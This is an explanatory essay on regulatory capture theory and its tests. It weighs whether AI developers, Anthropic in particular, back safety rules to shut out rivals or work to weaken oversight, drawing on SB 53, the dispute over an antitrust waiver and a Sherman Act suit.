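# How industry influence weakens safety oversight, and whether this is happening with AI

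## What regulatory capture is and how to test for it

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry brings about rules that benefit its firms at the public's expense. Such rules may burden a firm's rivals or barely restrict the firm itself. Scholars use the term for both, but people who argue about capture often have only one in mind.

According to Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein developed the theory in the 1950s. The economist George Stigler gave it its best-known form in 1971, arguing that industries acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Accusations of capture now tend to follow disasters. Critics made them after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and also against the US aviation regulator, which let Boeing employees approve much of Boeing's own work.

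In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) tried to define capture so that others could test claims of it. They say capture occurs when a regulated industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests. This can happen "in law or application", so the definition covers a legislature that writes a bad statute as well as an agency that stops enforcing a good one. Three terms in the definition are disputed and need explaining.

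The hardest part of a capture claim is defining the public interest. Some scholars would infer it from the repeated choices of democratic majorities, and others would calculate it with welfare economics. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these methods. They ask for a "defeasible" account, in which whoever alleges capture must say what policy would serve the public, specifically enough that a critic could show the account is wrong. This is hard to do because, as Engstrom (2013) points out in *Corralling Capture*, an advocate can present virtually any policy as good for the public, and a claim of capture always rests on a guess about what the regulator would have done without the industry's influence.

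People can disagree widely about what regulation should achieve, and AI is a good example. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, and the answers contained 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

Carpenter later offered a more workable test in an essay for ProMarket. One can define the public interest by the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld, then check whether an agency's policy serves the industry at the expense of that intent. This works for an agency that neglects its mandate, but works badly when the mandate itself is the problem. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, gives the example of the Minerals Management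 Service, the former US regulator of offshore drilling, which had to both promote oil production in the Gulf of Mexico and keep drilling safe. An agency can follow such a mandate faithfully and still protect the public poorly. And where the legislature has not yet acted, as often happens with a new technology, there is no statutory intent to measure against.

Carpenter and Moss include intent in their definition to separate capture from luck. An industry may benefit from a regulation because officials drifted from their purpose or made a mistake, or because a rule that serves the public happens to suit the industry too. These cases count as capture only if the industry, or some part of it, pushed for the result. Their wording is slightly inconsistent about what the industry must have intended. In one place they require firms to push regulation "actively and knowingly" away from the public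 interest, while elsewhere it seems enough that firms intended the change in policy. A company that fights a safety rule because it honestly believes the rule does no good intends the change but does not knowingly work against the public. The looser reading is easier to apply, since outsiders can document what a company lobbied for much more easily than what its executives believed.

"Regulated industry" is partly shorthand, because Carpenter and Moss allow that a labour union or an activist group could also steer regulation toward its own interests. They focus on business because it has a special position with respect to regulation, and because the earliest capture theorists did the same.

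### Kinds of capture

In entry-barrier capture, established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out or raise their costs. The firms want more regulation, or at least a certain kind of it, and the resulting weaker competition harms consumers. In corrosive capture, firms make rules or their enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. This harms the people the rules were supposed to protect. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think corrosive capture is probably now the more common of the two. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI still use "regulatory capture" to mean only entry-barrier capture.

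Corrosion can happen without anyone repealing a rule. An agency may have strong powers and hardly use them. A national regulator may declare that its authority displaces stricter state law. Two US banking agencies did this in the 1990s and early 2000s, when they ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks and thrifts they supervised. Firms may also reorganize to fall under the least demanding regulator available. Carpenter and Moss are more reluctant to speak of capture when an elected legislature loosens the rules, because voters have had some chance to approve or punish the change.

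When a US agency writes a rule, it must usually publish a proposal and take comments, so a favour to industry leaves a public record. Engstrom worries much more about smaller decisions, such as individual cases, enforcement actions and above all choices not to enforce, which courts have long treated as beyond review. He suggests that researchers who found little evidence of capture may have been studying the wrong decisions.

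Cultural capture differs from the other categories because it describes how influence works, not which way the rules move. Regulators come to share the industry's way of seeing things, without bribes or promised jobs. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they regard as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social networks. He describes a visit to a large institution in 2010 by staff who were setting up a new US consumer protection bureau for finance. When an executive there introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, the person, who worked for the institution's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

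A shared outlook could support entry barriers as well as weak rules. Carpenter and Moss expect it to favour weak rules, because every firm in an industry can join in arguing that regulation is a burden, whereas a campaign for entry barriers sets firms that would win against firms that would lose.

### The three-part test

From their definition Carpenter and Moss derive a standard of proof. Someone who claims that capture has occurred ought to provide:

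- a refutable account of the public interest;
- evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- evidence that the industry acted, with intent, in a way that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The requirement of a shift excludes cases where a company lobbies hard for a weak rule and loses, or where a regulator fails through its own incompetence. The industry must plausibly have helped cause the shift, but it need not be the only cause or even the main one. The test is plausibility because there are no controlled experiments to establish what caused a regulatory change.

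Under this test, showing that an industry benefits from a regulation is not enough to show capture. Stigler had recommended finding out who gains from a regulation and deducing its makers' true intentions from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners, and for organisations that represent them, will find some whether or not capture occurred. Statistical work has the same weakness. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, observes that a correlation between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes may reflect ordinary representation, or a point on which the industry and the public want the same thing.

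Motive is no better as evidence of capture, because nearly every regulated firm has one. Carpenter and Moss quote the crime novelist P. D. James, "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." They apply the point to a letter that capture theorists often cite. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will take the railroads' view. The letter is strong evidence of what one well-placed lawyer expected, but not of what the commission went on to do.

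A regulator's decision can benefit established companies without evidence that they procured it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, which benefited established stations, and later scholars treated this as a textbook case of those stations shutting out competitors. Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the historical record. According to Wallach, they found that broadcasters were divided and that some were the strongest supporters of expansion. They also found that radio engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to give up frequencies to commercial stations. Moss and Carpenter judge that there is essentially no evidence that the established stations procured the decision.

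Few cases clearly pass the test. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until it was abolished. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that regulatory agencies in general, including the Board, had used their discretion in favour of the firms they oversaw. But even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find the industry's intent and action hard to prove. Wallach takes this as an admission that probably no case satisfies the definition without controversy.

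### Whether the test is too strict

If hardly any case meets the standard for proving capture, the standard may be missing real cases. Firms do not usually write down that they intend to weaken a safety rule at the public's expense, and much of their influence happens in unrecorded conversations. Cultural capture is even harder to prove. Kwak accepts that it may not meet the book's definition of capture, and that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it decided an outcome, because there are always several possible explanations for an official's beliefs. He still thinks it would be a mistake to ignore it. A government that guards only against material self-interest will protect its decisions from bribery but not from other kinds of influence.

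Shapiro would shift the burden of proof. If an agency consistently adopts the policies that industry favours, he argues, capture should be presumed unless the agency or the industry shows that the agency did the best it could for the public under its mandate. He finds steady agreement between the two suspicious because most protective statutes tell agencies to provide as much protection as is reasonable, while industry generally wants the least stringent rules possible. Wei and colleagues take a middle position for AI. They require that industry influence caused an outcome against the public interest, but they drop intent as a separate element.

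Whether an agency counts as captured can depend on the test used. Shapiro considers the Minerals Management Service a clear case because of how far the oil industry drove its decisions and how bad the results were. Christopher Carrigan, who studied the agency for Carpenter and Moss's book, did not dispute that some of its officials took bribes and excessive gifts. But as Moss and Carpenter report his findings, pressure to favour production also came from voters and from the legislators who had given the agency conflicting aims. Under the three-part test, it is therefore uncertain how far the industry was responsible for the agency favouring production.

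Carpenter and Moss concede that their bar may lead them to under-diagnose capture, but they set it high because they believe over-diagnosis is far more common. For *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) surveyed interest groups that had taken part in 41 regulations and guidance documents at the US Food and Drug Administration. She gave them all the same definition of capture and asked whether it had occurred. Groups involved in the same proceeding disagreed, and those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say it had.

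This is a good reason to distrust accusations from the losing side. It is weaker evidence that people wrongly diagnose capture more often than they miss it, because the same bias presumably leads winners to overlook real capture, and the study could not count cases that nobody noticed. Wallach, criticizing Kwak in particular, raises another problem with loose standards. If an official's sympathy for an industry argument counts as a symptom of capture, nobody has to answer the argument. Engstrom similarly finds it hard to distinguish cultural capture from the ordinary process in which some ideas win and others lose.

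The strict test and Shapiro's presumption seem best suited to different purposes. A long run of industry-friendly decisions is a good reason to investigate an agency, and an investigation does little harm if it turns up nothing. Declaring the agency captured, and rebuilding or abolishing it for that reason, should require the evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

### Weak and strong capture

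Capture also comes in degrees. Weak capture reduces a regulation's net benefit but still leaves the public better off than having no regulation. Strong capture eliminates the net benefit. Moss and Carpenter express the difference as an inequality, where B is the benefits of a regulation, K is its costs, C is the loss that capture causes by lowering benefits or adding costs, and η is the smallest net benefit that makes a policy worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong when B − K − C falls below η.

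Suppose B is 100, K is 40 and η is 0, in any unit of welfare. Without capture, the regulation produces a net benefit of 60. If capture reduces this by 25, the public still gains 35, and the capture is weak. If capture reduces it by 70, the public loses 10, and the capture is strong. The dividing line is at C = 60, where capture cancels the entire net benefit.

Strength in this sense is distinct from the extent of the industry's influence. A regulation with benefits of 45 and costs of 40 has a net benefit of only 5, so a small distortion that reduces it by 10 is enough for strong capture. A regulation with benefits of 1,000 could lose 500 to an industry that dominated its regulator and still be well worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter expect strength and extent to be correlated in practice, though imperfectly, and suspect that strong capture is rare.

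The diagnosis matters because different kinds of capture call for different remedies. For weak capture, Engstrom would discuss better-designed agencies and adjustments to judicial review. Strong capture invites talk of abolishing whole agencies, and he is very sceptical of reforms that start from there. Abolition can make sense for entry barriers, because repealing a rule that does little except exclude competitors ends the harm.

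Corrosive capture is different. Weakening a rule usually lowers its costs as well as its benefits, so C has to be the net loss. Using the same numbers, suppose lax enforcement cuts the benefits from 100 to 10, while paperwork and staff keep the costs at 20. The regulation now yields −10, which is the strong case above. Repeal would bring that up to zero, a gain of 10. But the hazard that justified the rule remains, and a working regime could still deliver 60 units of net benefit. Repeal would give up that benefit for good and give the industry the rest of what it wanted. Replacing the regime could gain as much as 70. Industry may try to capture the new regulator too, but as long as the resulting loss is below 60, and leaving aside the cost of the changeover, the public does better with a replacement than with no regulation.

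Moss and Carpenter call this the "blow it up and start over again" solution and give two examples. The US Department of the Interior got rid of the Minerals Management Service after Deepwater Horizon, and France got rid of its medical products agency after the scandal over the drug Mediator. Both governments kept regulating the industries those agencies had overseen.

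## The view that safety rules protect large firms from competition

In his 1971 paper, "The Theory of Economic Regulation", George Stigler treated regulation as a product that governments supply and industries try to buy, and he thought firms most wanted protection from competitors. People who see AI safety rules as favoring the largest AI companies are using his argument.

### Stigler's argument

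Governments can coerce people, which private firms cannot do. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* lists four things Stigler thought an industry could want from this power: subsidies, control over who may enter the market, rules that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and prices fixed above the competitive level. Subsidies are usually not the first choice, because firms have to share them with any newcomer. Universities that lobby for more research money, for example, may then lose it to other universities. Control over entry avoids this problem. A government can provide it openly by requiring a licence, or less openly through a "grandfather clause", which exempts existing firms from a new requirement and so raises costs only for firms that arrive later.

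On this view, politicians agree to such rules, even though consumers have far more votes, because each firm has much more at stake than each consumer. Suppose a rule makes 50 million consumers each pay an extra $2 a year to an industry of five firms. Finding out about the rule would take a consumer more than $2 worth of time, so most never learn that it exists, and consumers offer politicians nothing to oppose it. Each firm gains $20 million a year, so it has good reason to learn the details, and five firms can agree fairly easily on how to split the cost of a lobbying campaign. They can offer politicians campaign contributions, jobs for party members and help in getting supporters to the polls.

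Stigler did not think every firm gets what it wants. He saw politics as an imprecise market in which small firms sometimes do better than their sales would suggest. But he saw little point in scolding regulators. He compared criticizing the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads to criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, anyone who wanted the commission to act differently would have to change who supported it politically.

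Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state regulation. The first was the limits states set on the size and weight of trucks as trucking expanded in the 1930s. He found looser limits where farmers relied more on trucks, presumably because of the farm lobby, and stricter limits where railroads carried freight over shorter distances, on which trucks compete most with trains. The second was the licensing of occupations such as beauticians, lawyers, embalmers and dentists. He expected states to license an occupation earliest where it had many members living close together in cities, since they could organise more easily. Larger occupations generally got licences earlier, but Stigler called the results "not robust".

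Neither test rules out a more innocent explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long rail hauls may have fewer people per square mile, so a heavy truck endangers fewer people there. The states that licensed an occupation first may also have been those where the most customers needed protection from bad practitioners.

An attempt to deregulate trucking provides better evidence. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, describes it in a chapter of Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later*. In 1970–71 Peltzman served on a US government committee that was considering more competition within and between trucking and rail. The truckers and their union lobbied hard to keep the existing rules, while the railroads and businesses that shipped goods, which stood to gain from competition, did not actively lobby for change. The reform was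 abandoned after Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, called a meeting and told the committee that the reform had to die. He said that most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and that the lobbying had frightened many of them.

This is one participant's recollection, and it shows an industry keeping an existing barrier rather than obtaining a new one. Still, it identifies who lobbied, whom they frightened and what resulted, which Stigler's correlations could not show.

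The Civil Aeronautics Board is still the closest thing to a proven case. In 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major airline on the main routes), according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson in The Alpena News. It is hard to think of a public interest that would require turning away every newcomer, though the airlines' role remains hard to prove.

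The theory also does not easily explain why these controls ended. The United States deregulated airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s, although firms in both industries had benefited from the old rules. Peltzman argues that surface freight was deregulated because the status quo had become too expensive. Inflation made falling prices politically valuable, and Congress was paying billions of dollars to cover the losses of bankrupt railroads. In 1975 Ford, by then president, revived the reform he had stopped in 1971. An industry can apparently keep its protection for decades and then lose it within a few years once other people notice what it costs them.

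### How a safety rule can hurt rivals

A rule can keep competitors out without mentioning them, as long as it costs them more than it costs the firms that support it. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Lancieri and Zingales say the computer maker Hewlett Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls for this reason.

Suppose a safety rule costs every firm $5 million a year, because each needs the same audit and compliance staff. That is 0.05% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in revenue, and 25% for a firm with $20 million. If both firms had a 20% profit margin before the rule, the large firm's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.995 billion, while the small firm goes from a $4 million profit to a $1 million loss.

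The large firm may even profit from the rule. At the same margin, it needs $25 million in extra sales to cover its compliance costs. If the rule drives two of these small rivals out of business and the large firm picks up all their customers, it gains $40 million in sales. A company can therefore have good reason to lobby for a rule that raises its own costs.

This argument depends on the cost of compliance being fixed. A rule that cost every firm 1% of its revenue would give large firms no such advantage, and a rule that applied only to large firms would help small ones.

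Politicians may not want to be seen doing favours for big companies, and the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" explains how they can do such favours without appearing to. When a state bans the sale of alcohol on Sundays, Baptists support the ban for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefit because their legal competitors have to close. The two groups need not cooperate. The Baptists give politicians a respectable argument for the ban, which the bootleggers support with money and influence.

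### The charge against AI companies

R Street, a US think tank that favours free markets, applies Yandle's theory to AI, with AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and the large AI developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many campaigners are sincere, but argues that the resulting rules would burden small firms and newcomers just as much as if industry had written them.

On this view, developers would want safety rules because their market is so competitive. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind, and firms under that much pressure may look to the state for relief. They are also well placed to get it, because lawmakers depend on them to explain the technology. This lets developers influence how a law defines the categories of company it covers. Established companies have already paid to build their lobbying operations, and nobody lobbies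 for companies that do not yet exist.

R Street mentions another motive, which is that companies expect harsher rules later if they stay out of politics now. This motive fits the theory less well, because a company that supports a mild rule to prevent a severe one is trying to limit regulation and may not care whether the mild rule hurts its rivals. R Street gives good reasons to suspect large developers, but it names no AI rule that has shut out a competitor.

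The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging startups. According to The Decoder, the dispute centred on SB 53, a California law on transparency and whistleblowers at AI companies. Anthropic was the only major AI company that openly backed it.

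Critics repeated the accusation whenever Anthropic asked for more regulation. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, made that accusation. It compared regulatory capture to letting the makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generic ones, and argued that Amodei's proposals would restrict open models, which anyone can download and run.

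In August Sacks said that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the US state offices that license drivers. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports Sacks's prediction that models would wait in long queues for approval while China adopted no such constraints. Delay could work much like a fixed cost, because a company that already sells successful models can live on that revenue while it waits, whereas a newcomer with one unreleased model has no sales to live on.

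Erickson also points out that two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund AI safety work. In his account, the people who own the company therefore pay for the movement that demands regulation of the company, which would mean that the bootleggers are financing the Baptists. The shared funding is a reason to look harder at who benefits from the movement's proposals, but it doesn't prove the funders' motive. People who fear AI might well fund safety campaigns and also invest in the company they expect to be most careful.

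### The request for an antitrust waiver

In September 2026 the argument moved from regulation to a proposed agreement among competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that each leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

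The second step is legally risky because US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start the work.

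The reaction was hostile across much of politics. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would grant the exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

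President Trump objected for nearly the opposite reason. Huamani reports that he asked why industry leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. Under the theory of raising rivals' costs, they would want such rules because their rivals would go bankrupt first. But Trump and Sacks cannot both be right about what strict regulation would do to Anthropic.

On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want triple damages and a court order against the conduct. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no internal documents. The plaintiffs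 treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They also cite the waiver request, arguing that executives who ask for an exemption must know they need one. As of October 3, the court had not certified the case as a class action, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

The lawsuit supports the capture theory less than it may seem to. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement that no government approved. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, or object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. If they are right, customers are paying for models that improve more slowly than they would under competition. That would be collusion, but it would not involve a captured regulator.

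A coordinated slowdown might even help challengers. In a post on X in August, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would restrain only the very best models and leave everyone else free to catch up, which he said would hurt the leading companies' business interests. In September he wrote that coordination would let the leading developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two statements are compatible if the first is about the leaders' position relative to challengers and the second is about their positions relative to each other. The capture charge then depends on whether the limits would ever apply to challengers too, since that would make it much easier for the companies now in front to stay there.

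### How well the view holds up

The theory's history is a reason for caution. The 1927 radio decision was considered a textbook case of entry-barrier capture until Moss and Decker checked the record. Moss and Carpenter note that listeners also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts, so the stations would have had little need to lobby for it.

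Someone who holds the view could answer that this is one case, and that Yandle's theory predicts broad public support, with the listeners as the Baptists. But if popular support and the lack of it both count as signs of capture, no evidence could count against the theory. A claim of capture therefore needs evidence of what the bootleggers did. For AI, this means showing that a company pushed for a particular provision and that the provision burdens its rivals more than it burdens the company.

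The exemptions for small developers are a more direct problem for the AI version of this argument. SB 53 is aimed at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The $5 million audit in the example above would cost a company at that threshold 1% of its revenue, and the $20 million firm would pay nothing. Amodei says Anthropic tries to design its proposals this way, to slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He also says the company has supported more rigorous testing for the leading models than for those behind them.

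Critics reply that these exemptions leave out the most important competitors. Anthropic's head of state government relations told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching the threshold. But a competitive model now costs billions of dollars to develop, and WIRED's report suggests that a handful of promising startups could reach the threshold. Erickson expects a federal approval process based on model size to let Anthropic through and keep startups out. He thinks the most exposed competitor is Meta, a very large company whose open models were about four months behind the best closed ones when he wrote.

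This reply is reasonable, because a company seeking protection would worry most about its closest competitors, but it changes the claim. A fixed audit cost is trivial for Meta and bearable for a startup with $500 million in revenue, so audit costs alone no longer support the argument. The critics would need to point to a rule that delays or forbids the release of challengers' models, and Congress has not passed one.

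A safety rule that favours large firms may still be worth having. Kahn observes that food safety rules are probably easier for restaurant chains than for family restaurants, and probably reduce the number of restaurants somewhat. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. AI companies are far fewer and need far more capital, so the comparison is little help in predicting how much competition would survive. It does show that an advantage for large firms is not enough reason to reject a safety rule. To tell weak capture from strong, one also has to ask whether the lost competition harms the public more than the added safety helps it.

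If this view is right, established AI companies should back rules that are costly for rivals to meet. They should try to narrow the exemptions for smaller developers and extend the rules to open models. They should also prefer audits to legal liability because, as Erickson argues, an audit costs about the same for everyone, while liability grows with what a product does. And they should rarely spend money to defeat rules that would be harder for their rivals to meet than for them. Outsiders can check these predictions against the companies' lobbying.

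## The view that industry more often weakens oversight

Stigler expected industries to seek regulation. Moss and Carpenter think firms now more often resist it, because governments regulate different things than they used to. Two contributors to their 2014 book, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the judge Richard Posner, describe firms' behaviour similarly, though Posner would not call it capture.

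### Why firms would want weaker rules

Most of the agencies that early capture theorists studied oversaw a single industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, could protect an airline by keeping out new competitors. From the 1970s, agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which are responsible for one kind of harm across many industries, became more prominent. The EPA's pollution limits may apply to a paper mill, a refinery and a power station, but the agency doesn't decide who may sell paper, so the main way it can favour the mill's owner is by demanding less of it.

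Firms can also unite more easily against a rule than in support of one that would help some of them at the expense of others. If a rule would ruin seven of an industry's ten firms and give their customers to the other three, the industry's trade association can hardly lobby for it. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

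Rules that cover many industries can favour some firms over others. The economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported in 1987 that US workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and called this "predation". The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He presumed that the cost now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reject both examples as proof of capture, since an uneven burden doesn't show that anyone sought it.

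The history of tobacco regulation shows how a company's interests can change. Cuéllar uses the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s as an example of an agency standing up to an industry. He finds it hard to see how the cigarette maker Philip Morris could have wanted the agency to regulate tobacco. Wallach disagrees, because Philip Morris lobbied aggressively for such regulation in the 2000s, and the rules could have kept upstart competitors out. Companies may fight regulation while they think they can avoid it and, once they can't, push for the rules that hurt their rivals most.

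Posner accepts that firms now mostly try to reduce the cost of complying with rules, but he thinks "capture" is the wrong word for this. In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014), he describes capture as a war that firms wage on an agency and win, which makes the agency their "vassal". An agency that the legislature created to protect established firms is therefore not captured, because the firms had nobody to defeat. A company that wants looser pollution limits only wants the EPA to leave it alone, so it doesn't need to take over the agency and use it against competitors. Posner suggests retiring the term because the old kind of capture has become rare.

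Moss and Carpenter keep the word "capture" because their definition depends on the direction of a policy change and who caused it, so it can cover an agency that gives way on one rule without coming under the industry's control. Posner's own metaphor also seems to allow for some corrosive capture, since an industry that wears down a safety agency until it stops enforcing the law has fought the agency and won. His argument is a better reason to use the word sparingly than to give it up.

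### How firms weaken oversight

The simplest way for industry to weaken oversight is to leave a law in place and get the agency to enforce it loosely. Carpenter's example is the Food and Drug Administration, which relies on fees from the drug companies whose products it reviews. According to Wallach, Carpenter thinks this reliance has let the industry shape the discussion of how to regulate drugs, resulting in hurried and lax reviews. Carpenter also found that the agency did not fit the older, protective kind of capture.

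Weak enforcement can have other causes, though. Critics of the US Mine Safety and Health Administration say its habit of getting tough only after fatal accidents is a sign of capture. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who studied the agency for the same book, instead propose "conditional forbearance", in which the agency is more lenient with mines under political leaders who favour business and stricter when an accident has shocked the public. They found that political appointees affected enforcement in addition to any influence from the industry. If voters chose a government that promised to go easy on business, lax enforcement may be what they voted for, even if it is bad for miners.

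Preemption weakens oversight when national rules override stricter state ones. According to Carpenter and Moss, it became a favourite way to deregulate under George W. Bush. The mortgage rulings mentioned earlier came from two national agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. After the rulings, the lenders they supervised had to follow only national rules. If those rules were weaker than a state's, borrowers there lost protection even though the state had repealed nothing. Preemption can also strengthen oversight, when a strict national rule replaces weaker state ones.

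Banks could also choose their markets or legal form so that the least rigorous regulator supervised them. This requires little or no lobbying. A regulator that loses banks whenever it is strict has a reason to be lenient. Each bank can say that it merely picked the legal form that suited it, so it is hard to prove that the industry intended to weaken oversight.

Threats work on officials who want to enforce the law. A company can let an agency know that a tough decision will bring a lawsuit, or trouble with the politicians who control its budget. Carpenter and Moss distinguish this from an implicit bribe, because the regulator gains nothing by giving in except avoiding punishment. A successful threat is also hard to detect, since the company never has to carry it out.

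Firms also have an advantage in knowledge. The political scientist Nolan McCarty built a mathematical model of regulation in complex fields, where officials depend on specialised information from the businesses they regulate. Firms can use this dependence to get rules they like. McCarty argues that the public may still do better under such rules than if the government banned the activity or left it unregulated, so rules that favour industry aren't proof of capture. Wallach doubts two of the model's assumptions: that a regulator can learn the true effects of its rules if it spends enough, and that firms fully understand the harm they do to society. The second assumption looks especially doubtful for AI, because developers often discover what a system can do only after training it.

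Firms can withhold information or supply so much that officials cannot check it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the second tactic "information capture". Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in public comments on US AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After removing very short comments, mass mailings and other unsuitable files, they used language models to extract and help classify the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources.

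This is evidence against one version of information capture, in which AI companies overwhelm agencies with technical references. It doesn't cover private meetings, and because it counts citations, it would miss an uncheckable claim that a company made about its own model. Tran and colleagues therefore conclude only that they found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

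Cultural capture can make other methods, such as bribes and threats, unnecessary. ProMarket describes Kwak's argument that, before the 2008 crisis, the financial sector won over federal regulators partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. Kwak (2016) writes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that this kind of influence is hard to prove, partly because researchers lack data on officials' social lives. Luigi Zingales, another contributor to the book, has a similar worry about the experts whom regulators consult. Academic economists want company data and sometimes board seats, and this may make their research friendlier to business.

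This view predicts that AI companies will try to weaken safety bills before they pass and will ask for national laws that override stricter state ones. It also predicts that they will prefer promises they can revise to duties an agency can enforce, and will withhold information officials need to check their claims.

### Whether weakening is more common

Moss and Carpenter write that industry pressure to reduce regulation is "probably now considerably more common" than pressure to expand it. Elsewhere in the chapter, they say more confidently that corrosive capture has largely replaced the older kind over several decades. They cite no systematic count to support either statement.

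The first statement is also about pressure, and failed pressure isn't capture. If firms made 90 attempts to weaken rules and won 5, and made 10 attempts to get barriers and won 6, most of the pressure would be corrosive, but 6 of the 11 cases of capture would be barriers. These numbers are invented, but nobody has published real ones that would rule out such a pattern.

Counting how often industry weakens oversight would be difficult, because decisions not to enforce a rule rarely leave a record. The count would also depend on which governments one included. Moss and Carpenter's argument rests largely on federal agencies, but American states still license many occupations, as they did when Stigler studied them.

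Later research on federal rulemaking examines how much influence businesses have, but it doesn't establish whether they use that influence more often to weaken rules or to exclude competitors. In a review of this research, Tran and colleagues report that early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence, while later work by Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence on final rules. Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it didn't change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially comments from well-resourced groups, and Love thinks they did so partly to protect the rule in court. Studies that use computers to compare large numbers of comments with final rules find weak associations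 at best.

More broadly, Wallach argues that the idea of capture helped politicians of both parties deregulate airlines, trucking and telephones in the 1970s, and that its new supporters want to use that success for the opposite purpose. He thinks their book applies a strict standard to old claims of capture and a looser one to new claims. His example is a chapter in which Yackee studied rules that the US Department of Transportation wrote between 2002 and 2005. She inferred capture from the industry's heavy and consistent influence, without saying what policy would have served the public. Wallach objects that businesses might have had the better arguments.

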